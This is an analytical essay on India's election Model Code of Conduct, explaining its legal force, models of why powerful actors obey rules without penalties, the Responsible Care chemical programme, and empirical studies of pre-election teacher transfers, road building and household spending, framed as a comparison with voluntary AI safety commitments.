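# When Unenforceable Codes of Conduct Constrain Powerful Actors: Election Codes and Voluntary AI Commitments

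## What India's election code says and what legal force it has

India's Model Code of Conduct (the Code) is a set of rules for parties, candidates and governments during an election. The Election Commission of India (the Commission), the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, applies it. Once the Commission announces the dates of an election, ministers may not announce grants, lay foundation stones for new projects, or promise roads or drinking water until the election is over. Parliament has never enacted the Code, and no court can fine a minister simply for breaking it, but sitting governments often obey it.

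That makes the Code a long-running test of when a rule without a legal penalty restrains someone powerful enough to ignore it. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made public promises about safety, many of which go further than any law requires. There are only a few years of experience by which to judge those promises, compared with more than sixty for India's rules.

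### The eight parts

The Code takes up six pages of the Election Commission of India's *Compendium of Instructions on Model Code of Conduct* (2024), and the 66 letters and instructions that interpret it take up almost two hundred more. The Code's title describes the rules as "for the guidance of political parties and candidates", though the text usually uses the verb "shall".

Much of the code concerns how parties treat voters and each other. Part I, on general conduct, forbids appealing to caste or religious feeling for votes and using temples, mosques or churches for election propaganda. Parties may criticise their rivals' policies, past record and work, but not their private lives. They may not picket the home of someone whose opinions they dislike. Parts II and III cover meetings and processions. Organisers must tell the police the time, place and route in advance, keep to the right of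 the road, and refrain from burning effigies of their opponents. Part IV, on polling day, prohibits liquor and bars party symbols from the slips that help voters find their names. Part V keeps everyone except voters and pass-holders out of the polling booth, and Part VI tells candidates to take their complaints to the Commission's observers. Part VIII, the newest, deals with election manifestos.

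Part VII is unusual because it binds the party in power, nationally or in a state. It begins with a broad duty to give no cause for any complaint that the party has used its official position for its campaign. Ministers may not combine official visits with electioneering or use government staff, cars and aircraft to help their party. They may not monopolise public grounds, helipads or government rest houses, which other parties must be able to use on the same terms. They must also avoid advertising the government's achievements at public expense. From the announcement, when the Commission publicly releases the election schedule, they may not make payments from discretionary funds, give new grants, lay foundation stones, promise roads, or make ad hoc appointments to government posts that might sway voters.

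*Model Code of Conduct* (2024), the Delhi Chief Electoral Officer's training slides for election staff, states that the Code applies nationwide during a general election to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. During a state election it applies in that state, and during a by-election it usually applies only in the district concerned. It also covers every body that the national or a state government funds, even in part.

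The code allows some government activity to continue. Work already begun on the ground may proceed, as may payments to people already identified by name under a welfare scheme. The government may provide emergency relief, but it needs the Commission's approval to announce a relief programme. The prime minister is exempt from the restrictions on ministers' visits, a large exemption when the prime minister is also the ruling party's chief campaigner.

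People can dispute whether a project is old or new, so the Election Commission of India tries to settle the question early. For the 2023 election in the state of Karnataka, it told its officers to obtain separate lists of projects already under way and projects not yet begun within 72 hours of the election's announcement. The officers could then check the lists when someone complained that a minister had started a new road.

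Some departments have been more cautious than the Commission wanted. In March 2014 the Ministry of Defence asked the Commission for permission to buy 6,400 tonnes of edible oil for the troops. The Commission replied that the Code did not apply to the defence forces and that the ministry need not ask again. Five years earlier it had complained to state electoral officers that they were passing on so many departmental queries that its staff had practically no time for anything else. These queries are decent evidence that civil servants treat the Code as binding, but weaker evidence that politicians do, since a minister can make a promise at a rally without any paperwork or signature.

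### From Kerala in 1960 to the manifesto rules of 2014

The Code began in the southern state of Kerala, where the administration tried to work out a code for the parties during the 1960 assembly election, according to The Week's *Model Code of Conduct for elections originated in 1960* (2024). It produced a modest list of dos and don'ts about meetings, processions, speeches and posters. Before the 1962 general election, the Commission circulated the rules to the recognised parties and asked state governments to get the parties to accept them.

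At that stage the Code mainly covered how rival parties treated one another, and it barely addressed the advantage a party gets from controlling the treasury and the police. Business Standard's *Lok Sabha polls* reports that in 1979 the Commission convened a conference of parties to discuss a more comprehensive code. The version that followed added the rules for the party in power, which are now Part VII.

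For another decade the Commission applied those rules leniently. In 1991 it reissued the Code in consolidated form and began to apply it much more strictly under T.N. Seshan, a chief election commissioner who was willing to confront the government. The Commission's conduct had changed far more than the Code's wording, which suggests that the Code's force does not come from its wording alone.

The manifesto rules came from a court case. Parties in the state of Tamil Nadu had promised voters free television sets and kitchen appliances, and a citizen, S. Subramaniam Balaji, challenged the practice. In July 2013 the Supreme Court held that a manifesto promise is not a "corrupt practice" under election law, but it also thought that such giveaways damage free and fair elections "to a large degree". It directed the Commission to write guidelines in consultation with the parties. The parties disagreed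 among themselves, and some insisted that making such offers was their right and their duty to voters. The Commission issued the guidelines anyway in February 2014.

The Commission's guidelines are mild. A manifesto should explain the rationale for its promises and indicate broadly how the party would pay for them, and parties should avoid promises likely to "exert undue influence on the voters". Parties don't have to submit costings. The Court acknowledged that parties generally publish manifestos before the election is announced, when the Commission would strictly have no authority over them, but it made an exception because manifestos are directly connected with the election.

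### Consent, Article 324 and the criminal law

Parliament did not make the Code, and the traditional view is that its authority comes from consent. The Week describes the Code as a set of conventions on which all the stakeholders agreed. This lets the Commission answer a party that objects by pointing out that parties themselves accepted the rules. But consent is weak support for Part VII, the rules for the party in power. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which came to lead the national government in 2014, was founded in 1980, the year after the conference on those rules. It consented only by campaigning under them and complaining when its rivals broke them. There was no consensus on Part VIII.

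The firmer basis for the Commission's authority is Article 324 of the Constitution, which gives it the superintendence, direction and control of elections. The leading case on the article's meaning is *Mohinder Singh Gill v. Chief Election Commissioner* (1978). During the 1977 parliamentary election, a mob destroyed ballot papers at the count in Ferozepur, Punjab. The Commission cancelled the poll in the whole constituency, although the election statute provided only for fresh polls at particular polling stations. Gill, a candidate who believed he had nearly won, argued that the Commission had no such power. The Supreme Court held that it did, because legislators cannot foresee everything that might go wrong in an election and Article 324 lets the Commission act in situations the law does not cover. Where a valid law exists, the Commission must follow it, and in either case it must act fairly.

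The second half of that holding has limited the Commission in practice. The Commission lost *A.C. Jose v. Sivan Pillai* (1984), which the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, cites alongside *Gill* as authority for the Commission's residual power. It had introduced voting machines in part of a Kerala constituency when the existing rules provided for ballot papers, and the Court would not let it override those rules. Article 324 therefore allows the Commission to fill gaps in the law, as it does with the Code.

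In the manifesto case, the Supreme Court called Article 324 the "fountainhead" of the Commission's power to issue instructions under the Code. The ruling establishes that the Commission may issue them, but it does not make disobedience a crime. Neither *Gill* nor the manifesto judgment set a fine or prison term for a breach.

Some breaches do carry such penalties, because other laws forbid the same acts. The main ones are the Representation of the People Act, 1951, which governs the conduct of elections, and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced the Indian Penal Code in 2024. The 1951 Act contains ordinary offences and also "corrupt practices", for which a High Court can void a candidate's election. The table pairs some of the Code's rules with the corresponding legal provisions that the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, lists.

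| Conduct that the Code forbids | Matching law |
|---|---|
| Appealing to caste or communal feeling for votes | Corrupt practice and offence (1951 Act, sections 123(3) and 125) |
| Bribing voters | Corrupt practice (1951 Act, section 123(1)) and offence (Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, section 170) |
| Holding public meetings in the last 48 hours before the close of the poll | Offence (1951 Act, section 126) |
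| Breaking up a rival's meeting | Offence (1951 Act, section 127) |
| Announcing grants or laying foundation stones after the announcement | None listed |
| Advertising the government's achievements at public expense | None listed |

Part I of the Code mostly repeats what the law already requires of candidates, but Part VII has almost no equivalent in statute. The closest is section 123(7) of the 1951 Act, which makes it a corrupt practice for a candidate to obtain campaign help from government servants. The Allahabad High Court relied on that provision in 1975 when it voided the election of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi. But the provision covers the use of officials in a candidate's own contest, so it does not prevent a minister from announcing a new irrigation scheme three weeks before the vote.

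### In what sense the Code is unenforceable

A code is unenforceable, as the term is used here, if breaching it is not in itself an offence or a ground for a court-ordered penalty, though some of the same acts may break other laws. India's Code meets this definition. For example, if a chief minister, the head of a state government, lays the foundation stone of a hospital the day after the election is announced, the police cannot bring a charge and a judge cannot impose a fine for that act alone. If the chief minister's party then wins, the breach by itself is not a ground for overturning the result.

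The Commission's officials are not quite consistent about the Code's legal force. The Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, tells staff that the Code "is not enforceable by law", but three slides later says that the general perception of it as self-regulation is mistaken because "its violation attracts specific penal action". The second statement is true only of acts that other laws punish, so it overstates the legal force of the Code as a whole, and of Part VII in particular.

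The Commission can still do more than complain when a party violates the Code, so calling the Code "unenforceable" can mislead. Under paragraph 16A of the Election Symbols (Reservation and Allotment) Order, 1968, the Commission may suspend or withdraw the party's recognition after giving it a reasonable chance to defend itself. No court conviction is needed first. Recognition matters because it gives a party the exclusive use of its symbol, which many Indian voters use to find the party on the ballot.

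The Election Commission of India also has power over the officials who would have to carry out a breach of the Code. On the day an election is announced, it writes to the Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, and to the heads of the state civil services to tell them that the Code is in force. Its 2019 letter banned the transfer of all officers connected with the election, so a state government could not move an inconvenient police chief without the Commission's clearance. A department that wants an exception must first persuade a screening committee of senior state officials, whose recommendation goes to the Commission through the state's chief electoral officer. Much of Part VII therefore works without punishment, by requiring permission in advance. This system works well against actions that require paperwork, such as a new grant or a transfer order, but much less well against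 speeches.

For most of the Code's life, the Commission has had consent, constitutional authority and a hold over officials, yet the Code's effect has varied a great deal. Four other conditions seem to explain much of the variation. Escalation means that the enforcer can follow a warning with a harsher step, and that the violator expects it to. Publicity means that voters, rivals and the press learn of a breach and hold it against the violator. Timing means that the duties begin before the forbidden act has had its effect, and that the enforcer responds while a response still matters. This is why the Code's start date has long been disputed and why proposals to turn the Code into a statute divide its supporters. Independence means that the enforcer does not depend, for appointment or survival in office, on the people it has to restrain.

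## Why a powerful actor might obey a rule without legal penalties

A minister who promises a new road two weeks before an election may win votes, and no court will punish the promise. Economists and political scientists have offered several explanations for why ministers might still hold back. The simplest, which requires no enforcer, is that a ruling party restrains itself because its rivals will one day hold office, or already do in another state, and could use the same tactic against it.

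### Mutual restraint

Suppose two parties compete in repeated elections, and in each election each party either keeps to the code or breaks it. If both keep to it, each gets a payoff of 6. If both break it, each gets 2, because their advantages cancel out and both have spent money and lost goodwill. If only one breaks it, that party gets 10 and its rival gets 0. In a single election both would break it, because a party gets 10 instead of 6 by breaking it if its rival keeps to it, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival breaks it.

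Repetition can change that. Suppose each party keeps to the code for as long as the other does, and after the first breach breaks it at every later election. Let δ stand for patience, meaning the value a party puts today on one unit of payoff at the next election. Keeping to the code is worth 6 + 6δ + 6δ² and so on, which adds up to 6/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth 10 now and 2 at every later election, or 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore pays if

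6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 6 ≥ 10 − 8δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. For other payoffs, the threshold is the extra gain from breaking the code once (here 10 − 6) divided by the difference between the payoffs from breaking it alone and breaking it together (here 10 − 2).

The 0.5 threshold is harder to meet when elections are further apart. A party that values each year at 90 percent of the year before values a payoff five years away at 0.59 of its full value, just above the threshold. At 85 percent a year, the figure is 0.44, and the party breaks the code. India's frequent state elections make the threshold easier to meet because rivals can retaliate sooner.

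The threshold also rises for a party that expects to stay in power. It would commit most of the breaches and suffer few of them, so it might value mutual breach at 5 instead of 2. It would then need a δ of at least 0.8. A party that expected never to be in opposition would have almost no reason of this kind to follow the code.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski used similar reasoning to explain why parties accept elections at all, and Fearon (2006) formalizes the argument in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*. In this account, rules survive when they give each side roughly what it could get without them. Suppose one party would win a violent struggle for power with probability 0.7, and the struggle would destroy a fifth of what the winner gets to control. Both parties then prefer elections only if the stronger party's chance of winning them is between 0.56 and 0.76. Below that range the stronger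 party would do better by fighting, and above it the weaker party would.

Fearon thinks the argument fails as an explanation of elections. If the parties only need a way to share power over time, they could toss a coin, or let one of them govern and divide the spoils in fixed proportions. The same objection applies to mutual restraint as an explanation of the Code. It shows why two parties might treat each other leniently, but they could do so through a tacit understanding, without a written text or a commission to interpret it.

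### A line that everyone can see

Fearon's own explanation starts from the difficulty of acting together. In the model, a ruler divides a sum of money among many citizens and keeps whatever is left. The citizens can remove the ruler only if enough of them protest at once, and protesting is a burden, so nobody wants to do it alone. If each citizen sees only their own share, and small protests go unnoticed, the citizens end up with nothing because none of them can tell whether the others are angry enough to protest. Regular elections help because everyone can see when a ruler cancels one and knows that everyone else has seen it too.

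This builds on a model from *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) that explains why officials respect citizens' rights. The model treats enforcing those rights as a coordination problem. Two groups live under one sovereign, who can get away with mistreating either group unless both resist. A constitution works if both groups use it to decide when to resist together, even if only one has been mistreated. The sovereign then stays within the constitution's limits out of self-interest.

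An election code can help the people who might punish a government (rival parties, editors, voters, civil servants and the Commission itself) agree on what counts as a violation. Most governments do something before an election that somebody considers unfair, and without a code these people would have to agree each time on what was unfair enough to act on. The ban on laying foundation stones after the election is announced settles one such question in advance. The date and the ceremony are both public, so there is little to dispute. Part VII's broad duty to give no cause for complaint is much less useful here, because a party's supporters and opponents will read it differently.

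*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) extends the idea to law in general. Its model has no police and no court with enforcement power. Ordinary people punish offenders by withdrawing cooperation or damaging their reputations, and an institution defines which acts deserve punishment. Suppose two shops buy from the same supplier. If only one boycotts the supplier over a bad delivery, the supplier loses little, but a joint boycott hurts. The shops may disagree about what counts as a bad delivery, so they need a common standard. Each also needs a reason to join a boycott over the other's loss, and it has one because staying out would show everyone, including the supplier, that joint boycotts are over.

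Both shops will help enforce the standard only if it suits them well enough and often enough. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that it must be stable, open, clear and universal, qualities people usually associate with the rule of law. A code that seemed to go against one side every time would lose that side's help. This is one reason the impartiality of a code's interpreter matters even when the interpreter has no power to punish.

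These models show that a code without legal penalties can hold, but not that it will. Fearon's game always has another stable outcome, in which the ruler takes everything and citizens stay at home because they expect each other to. Hadfield and Weingast admit that they cannot yet say how to build legal order where it is missing. Breaches that are hard to see are another problem. Fearon's published version of *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) treats blatant rigging as a public signal for protest, but subtle fraud can undermine the threat of protest because people cannot be sure it happened.

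An outsider with a reputation for honesty can reduce that uncertainty. Marinov and Hyde (2014), in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argue that reputable foreign election observers help citizens unite against a regime that cheats, and also discredit losers who allege fraud after a clean vote. They report that patterns of post-election protest fit this argument. Observers also benefit honest governments, because where nobody can tell a clean election from a crooked one, the opposition will allege fraud either way and a government gains little by behaving well.

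### Mild steps backed by severe ones

Punishment can come from a crowd, but most codes also have someone in charge of applying them, whose usual tools are letters and warnings. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained how such tools can work by arranging a regulator's options in a pyramid. Persuasion, which settles most cases, is at the base. Above it are warning letters, then civil and criminal penalties, and finally the suspension or loss of a licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the offender resists, and comes back down if the offender cooperates.

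The steps depend on one another. A regulator that could only revoke licences would rarely do so, because the penalty is out of proportion to most offences, and companies would know this. If it could only send letters, companies could ignore them. When a regulator has the full set of steps, companies take a letter more seriously because harsher penalties might follow, and much of the effect of the severe penalties comes from the threat of using them.

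After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, for example, American nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, a federal agency that Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the agency its assessment of a plant. The agency then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

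Two referrals and one shutdown are limited evidence, and the industry had other advantages. It contained few companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a plant that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to cheaper rivals. The example still shows that a private body with mild powers can rely on a public body's power to impose severe penalties.

### Self-regulation under threat of legislation

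A government can also threaten a whole industry with a law. Political scientists call this the shadow of hierarchy. An industry that expects legislation may write its own rules first, hoping to make the law unnecessary or at least to get terms it prefers.

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental agreements in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation prompted companies to regulate themselves. Once the agreements had headed off the legislation, however, the threat was weak, and how well each industry carried out its agreements depended on its market incentives. Fear of a law can therefore explain why an industry makes a promise, but that fear may fade by the time the industry has to keep it.

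A credible threat of legislation is not always enough to produce even a promise to self-regulate. Meyer examined intermodal transport, in which freight moves between ships, trains and lorries in the same container. The European Commission threatened to legislate, the industry believed it, and public authorities had a fairly high degree of control over the private negotiations. The theory predicts self-regulation under these conditions, but the industry failed to deliver it, an outcome Meyer calls "rather puzzling".

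### Responsible Care

The best-known test of a code without penalties comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

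Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices in total. The codes required companies to follow these practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and submitted a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

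King and Lenox asked whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

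The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and dirtier than others in their sector. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. The estimated difference at company level, −0.045 a year (standard error 0.014), was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement. King and Lenox also compared absolute emissions in 1990–1996 with the three years before. They found that the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and by less than 2 for members.

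These results do not show that Responsible Care made companies dirtier. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, though this method has little data to draw on because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would make them look worse than they were. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it, in which case non-members are a poor basis for comparison. Still, the data show no visible advantage from membership, even though the programme's stated purpose was to improve its members.

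King and Lenox blame opportunism. Membership was a "smoke screen" because it made good and bad companies look alike to outsiders and let a careless company cite its membership in its defense after an accident. King and Lenox suspect that such a code needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who have no stake in the industry and know enough to detect cheating.

The industry later changed the programme. Its representative replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. King's later essay, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, cites a federal report that credits the research with directly helping the programme fulfil its promise. King thinks effective programmes discipline their members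 through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

### A compliance condition

The following inequality puts these arguments together. It is a simplification and comes from none of the works above. An actor complies with a code if

p × d × (q × S + R) > B.

Here B is what the actor gains from a breach, and p is the chance that somebody notices it. The enforcer escalates with probability q, and S is the actor's loss if that happens. R is the loss from the public's reaction, such as lost votes, bad press and departing customers. It is negative if the actor's supporters approve of the breach. The share of these losses that remains after a delay is d, which ranges from 1 for an immediate response to 0 for one that comes too late to matter.

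In the baseline case, a breach would gain a party 10, there is an 80 percent chance that someone notices, the possible penalty is 50 and the public cost is 2. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Case | q | d | R | Expected cost | Result when B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation is unlikely | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5.6 | Breach |
| Escalation is likelier | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 13.6 | Compliance |
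| Escalation is likelier but slow | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.8 | Breach |
| Escalation is likelier but supporters approve | 0.3 | 1 | −8 | 5.6 | Breach |

The first two cases differ only in how likely the party thinks escalation is. The party breaks even at a probability of 0.21, so the enforcer can secure obedience while leaving most breaches unpunished. But the same enforcer can easily fail, as the last two cases show. A ruling doesn't secure obedience if it arrives after half its value has gone, or if the party's voters enjoy the offence, even when the ruling is prompt.

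Publicity can even encourage a breach. With q at 0.1 and R at −8, the bracket comes to −3. The party then gains from being noticed, on top of any gain from the breach itself, so it has a reason to break the rule publicly.

The four conditions from the previous section correspond to terms in the inequality. Escalation corresponds to q and S, publicity to p and R, and timing to d. Independence mainly affects q, because an enforcer that owes its job to the government is less likely to act against it. Retaliation by rivals, which is the only enforcement in the repeated game, is part of S.

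Responsible Care was weak on nearly every term. Companies assessed their own compliance, so p was low. The association had expelled nobody, so q was close to zero. The public could not tell members apart, so R was small for any one of them. Under these conditions, only a company with very little to gain from slacking would have made much effort.

B is the gain from a breach over the best permitted alternative, which may be nearly as good. A minister who can announce the road the day before the Code takes effect loses little by staying silent the day after, so the Code achieves very little even though the minister complies.

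Nobody can measure most of these quantities, and the actor's decision depends on what it believes them to be. The quantities also affect one another, since an enforcer is more likely to escalate when the public is angry. R combines the reactions of several audiences. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, treats a leader's own supporters as the judges who hold the leader to past promises. Anger among those supporters may therefore hurt the leader far more than disapproval from people who would never have voted for the party.

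The inequality also assumes that the actor calculates whether to obey. Some ministers obey out of habit, or because they think the rule is right. Hadfield and Weingast review research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others that found people are more likely to comply with legal rules they believe treat them fairly. Someone who obeys for such reasons may never consider the gain from a breach. Sincere belief could explain why a government obeys when the inequality implies it would not, though outsiders can't easily tell whether a party is sincere or merely cautious.

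The most serious omission is that a government is made up of many people. A minister who wants to hand out grants during a campaign needs officials to draw up the orders and release the money. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) shows how such officials can make legal limits on rulers self-enforcing. Administrators may refuse an illegal order if they expect to suffer for carrying it out after the ruler has lost power, and their choice also depends on whether they expect their colleagues to refuse. Dragu and Polborn had human rights law in mind, and a breach of the Code is much less serious and often not illegal. But the same reasoning applies to an Indian civil servant who expects the opposition to win and can cite the Commission's letter as a reason to refuse.

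## What has been measured about the code's effect on governments

If officials hold back grants and transfers while the Code is in force, government records should show it. Economists have studied many of those records and find that Indian governments behave differently around elections. But hardly any of these studies set out to test the Code, and they provide little direct evidence of its effect.

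States vote in different years, so a researcher can compare a state that is about to vote with one that is not. But every state votes under the Code, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the election's incentives and the Code's restraint. If governments approved 10 percent more roads before an election, for example, the Code may have had no effect, or it may have held down an increase that would otherwise have been 30 percent.

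### Teacher transfers

The Code bans the transfer of officials connected with an election, and Indian teachers staff polling booths. Governments have reason to value their control over teachers' postings. *Electoral Incentives and Educational Outcomes* (2025) links better exam results around elections to teachers working harder because the government controls their postings.

Fagernäs and Pelkonen (2016), in *Teachers, Electoral Cycles and Learning in India*, used a national database to follow public primary schools from 2005 to 2011. The database has no identification number for teachers, so they matched teachers within each school by sex and date of birth. They counted a teacher aged 18 to 55 as transferred if the school no longer listed that person a year later. This gave them about 9.5 million yearly observations and an average transfer rate of 17.1 percent. They used the constitutional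 five-year schedule to predict when each state would vote, because governments sometimes call early elections when it suits them.

In the year after an election, the transfer rate was 9.2 percentage points higher (standard error 2.1) than in the third year after one, an increase of about half. Hiring also rose modestly. Two years after an election, the average school had 0.05 more teachers, less than 2 percent of its staff.

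*How electoral cycles affect school systems*, a summary that Fagernäs and Pelkonen wrote for UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, offers two possible explanations for this increase. The Code may create a backlog of transfers that officials have to postpone until the campaign ends. A new government may also move teachers to suit its own plans or its friends.

Backlogs do happen. Fagernäs and Pelkonen cite earlier research that found the Code had delayed teacher recruitment in the states of Bihar and Haryana. More recently, *Temp teachers' appointment may get postponed* (Vijayakumar, 2024) reported that officials in Tamil Nadu had put teachers' transfer sessions on hold because the Code was still in force. Tamil Nadu had voted more than a month earlier, but the national election was still going on elsewhere. The delay threatened to postpone the hiring of temporary teachers by at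 least a month, in a state that had needed more than 14,000 of them the year before.

Annual data cannot show how much of the national increase comes from such delays. Suppose a state moves 1,000 teachers a month, the Code stops all transfers for two months, and the state moves the 2,000 waiting teachers as soon as the Code lifts. If the freeze and the catch-up both happen between one autumn's school records and the next, the yearly total is still 12,000 and the freeze doesn't appear in the data. If the records are due after the freeze but before the catch-up, the first year's total is 10,000 and the second's is 14,000. A new government that chose to move 2,000 extra teachers, with no backlog to clear, would produce totals of 12,000 and 14,000. Only the lower total in the first year distinguishes delayed transfers from extra ones, and a government that rushed transfers through before the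 Code began could bring that total back up to 12,000.

Fagernäs and Pelkonen found no dip in transfers in the election year. Their estimate was 2.1 points above the comparison year, with a standard error of 1.9. The increase afterwards also looks large for a short freeze. If transfers happened evenly through the year, a two-month freeze would hold back a sixth of them, or about 2.9 points. The freeze could hold back 9 points only if it covered the main transfer season in most states.

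The timing also fits poorly with a backlog. Fagernäs and Pelkonen date each transfer by the last autumn in which the teacher appeared in the school's records, and transfers peak among teachers who last appeared in the autumn of the year after the election. For an election in April 2008, these teachers left after autumn 2009, well over a year after the vote. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they treat changes between autumn 2008 and autumn 2009 as the post-election effect, which would fit a backlog better.

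The later journal version, Fagernäs and Pelkonen (2020), has a section on whether the bunching of transfers is political or mechanical. In its abstract, which appeared online in 2018, Fagernäs and Pelkonen describe the reorganisation as "partly related to political turnover". A backlog could still explain part of the increase, but it is hard to credit all of it to the Code.

Whatever its cause, the disruption seems to harm pupils' learning. Test scores in government schools were up to 0.15 standard deviations lower in the period after an election, while scores in private schools barely changed. If a backlog is part of the cause, obeying the Code contributes to the lower scores.

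### Roads and state budgets

Part VII was written to stop ministers from promising things like new roads. Basistha, Dhillon and Roy Chaudhuri (2024), in *Elections and Rural Road Construction*, examined 150,000 roads built in 18 states between 2000 and 2013 under a national programme, the Pradhan Mantri Gram Sadak Yojana. The central government pays for the roads and must approve each one, and state governments build them. State legislators have no budget of their own for the programme, but they comment on the plans and lobby the officials who draw them up.

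The researchers assigned each road to one of about 3,000 state constituencies and recorded when the government approved it, awarded the contract and finished construction. The table gives the change in the yearly number of roads per constituency, compared with the first year of a legislator's term.

| Year of term | Approvals (average 4.80) | Contracts awarded (average 4.35) | Completions (average 3.54) |
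|---|---|---|---|
| Second | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.19 |
| Third | +1.66 | +0.48 | −0.10 |
| Fourth | +1.59 | +1.55 | +0.34 |
| Fifth (election year) | −0.68 | +0.66 | +0.96 |

Road approvals in the fourth year of the term are a third above the average, and completions in the fifth are 27 percent above it. The average road takes about 1.6 years from contract to completion, so a politician who wants to show voters a finished road has to start early. Roads completed in the election year had planned construction times about 19 days shorter than those completed in the first year, which suggests that politicians favoured easier projects. Basistha and colleagues found no significant change in cost, delay or quality.

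The evidence for a fourth-year spike in approvals is weaker than the paper suggests. The third-year increase is slightly larger but varies too much between states to be statistically significant, and the fourth-year increase is significant only at the 10 percent level (p = 0.08). The introduction puts the spike at two extra roads, or 40 percent, but the main table gives 1.59 roads, or 33 percent, which is the safer figure. The paper's alternative methods give higher estimates of 44 and 46 percent. University of Warwick's *Do elections affect infrastructure projects?* (2024) repeats the figures of one and a half roads and 40 percent. Basistha, Dhillon and Roy Chaudhuri (2026) have since published the study in *Economic Development and Cultural Change*, and its abstract reports the pre-election increase without giving its size.

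The study does not mention the Code, but its results suggest that the Code interferes little with this kind of electioneering. The Code applies for a matter of weeks near the end of the fifth year, long after the government has approved the road, and it allows work already begun on the ground to continue. Legislators cannot lay a foundation stone during the campaign, but the programme requires a signboard at each end of the road within 15 days of the work order, so voters can see that a road is coming.

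Approvals fall sharply between the fourth and fifth years of the term, by about 2.3 roads per constituency. The ban on new schemes could explain the fall, but it covers only a small part of the fifth year. Legislators may also approve fewer roads that year because they know the roads will not be ready by polling day.

Better-informed voters may restrain politicians more than the Code does here. The estimates imply that a constituency gains 4.9 extra approvals in the fourth year if none of its villages has access to newspapers or magazines, and no extra approvals if all of them do. Villages with newspapers differ from those without them in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

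*Political Cycles in a Developing Economy* (Khemani 2000) gives a rough picture of what governments did before the Commission began enforcing the Code strictly in 1991. It uses the budgets and road-building records of 14 large states from 1960 to 1994. Nearly all the elections it covers came before strict enforcement, and many came before the Code had any real rules for the party in power.

Even then, state governments' deficits did not change before scheduled elections. The governments cut some taxes on producers and spent more on investment, but they spent less on subsidies and salaries. The large effect was on road building, which increased without a matching increase in road spending. Khemani attributes this to politicians managing public works more diligently when an election is near.

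Khemani's result is a reason not to credit the Code for every pre-election excess that fails to appear. State deficits were steady before anyone enforced the Code, so steady deficits in recent budgets do not show that it is working. The road-building cycle existed before strict enforcement and continued afterwards. The two studies measure different kinds of road-building, so they cannot show whether the cycle shrank.

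### Money that reaches households

Parties can also spend on voters directly. *Cash for Votes* (Mitra, Mitra and Mukherji, 2017), a University of Kent discussion paper, looks for signs of bribes in national surveys of household spending from 2004 to 2012. Households are unlikely to tell a surveyor about a bribe, but those that have received one may report buying more food or liquor.

The design compares households surveyed shortly before a state election with others surveyed earlier. A 30-day window, for instance, compares the last 30 days before the vote with the 30 days before that. The design then subtracts the same difference in neighbouring states that were not voting, to remove seasonal changes. With windows of 30 days or more, households close to an election spent significantly more. With a 10-day window they spent less, but that result was only marginally significant. Mitra and colleagues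 think parties hand out much of the money weeks or months ahead, so with a short window both groups have already received it. That is plausible, but it is also the kind of explanation people come up with after seeing a result.

The breakdown by product is more informative. Spending on pulses rose by about 10 percent in the longer windows. Spending on intoxicants, mainly local liquor, rose in windows of 10 to 20 days, when the Code is in force and police are looking for liquor.

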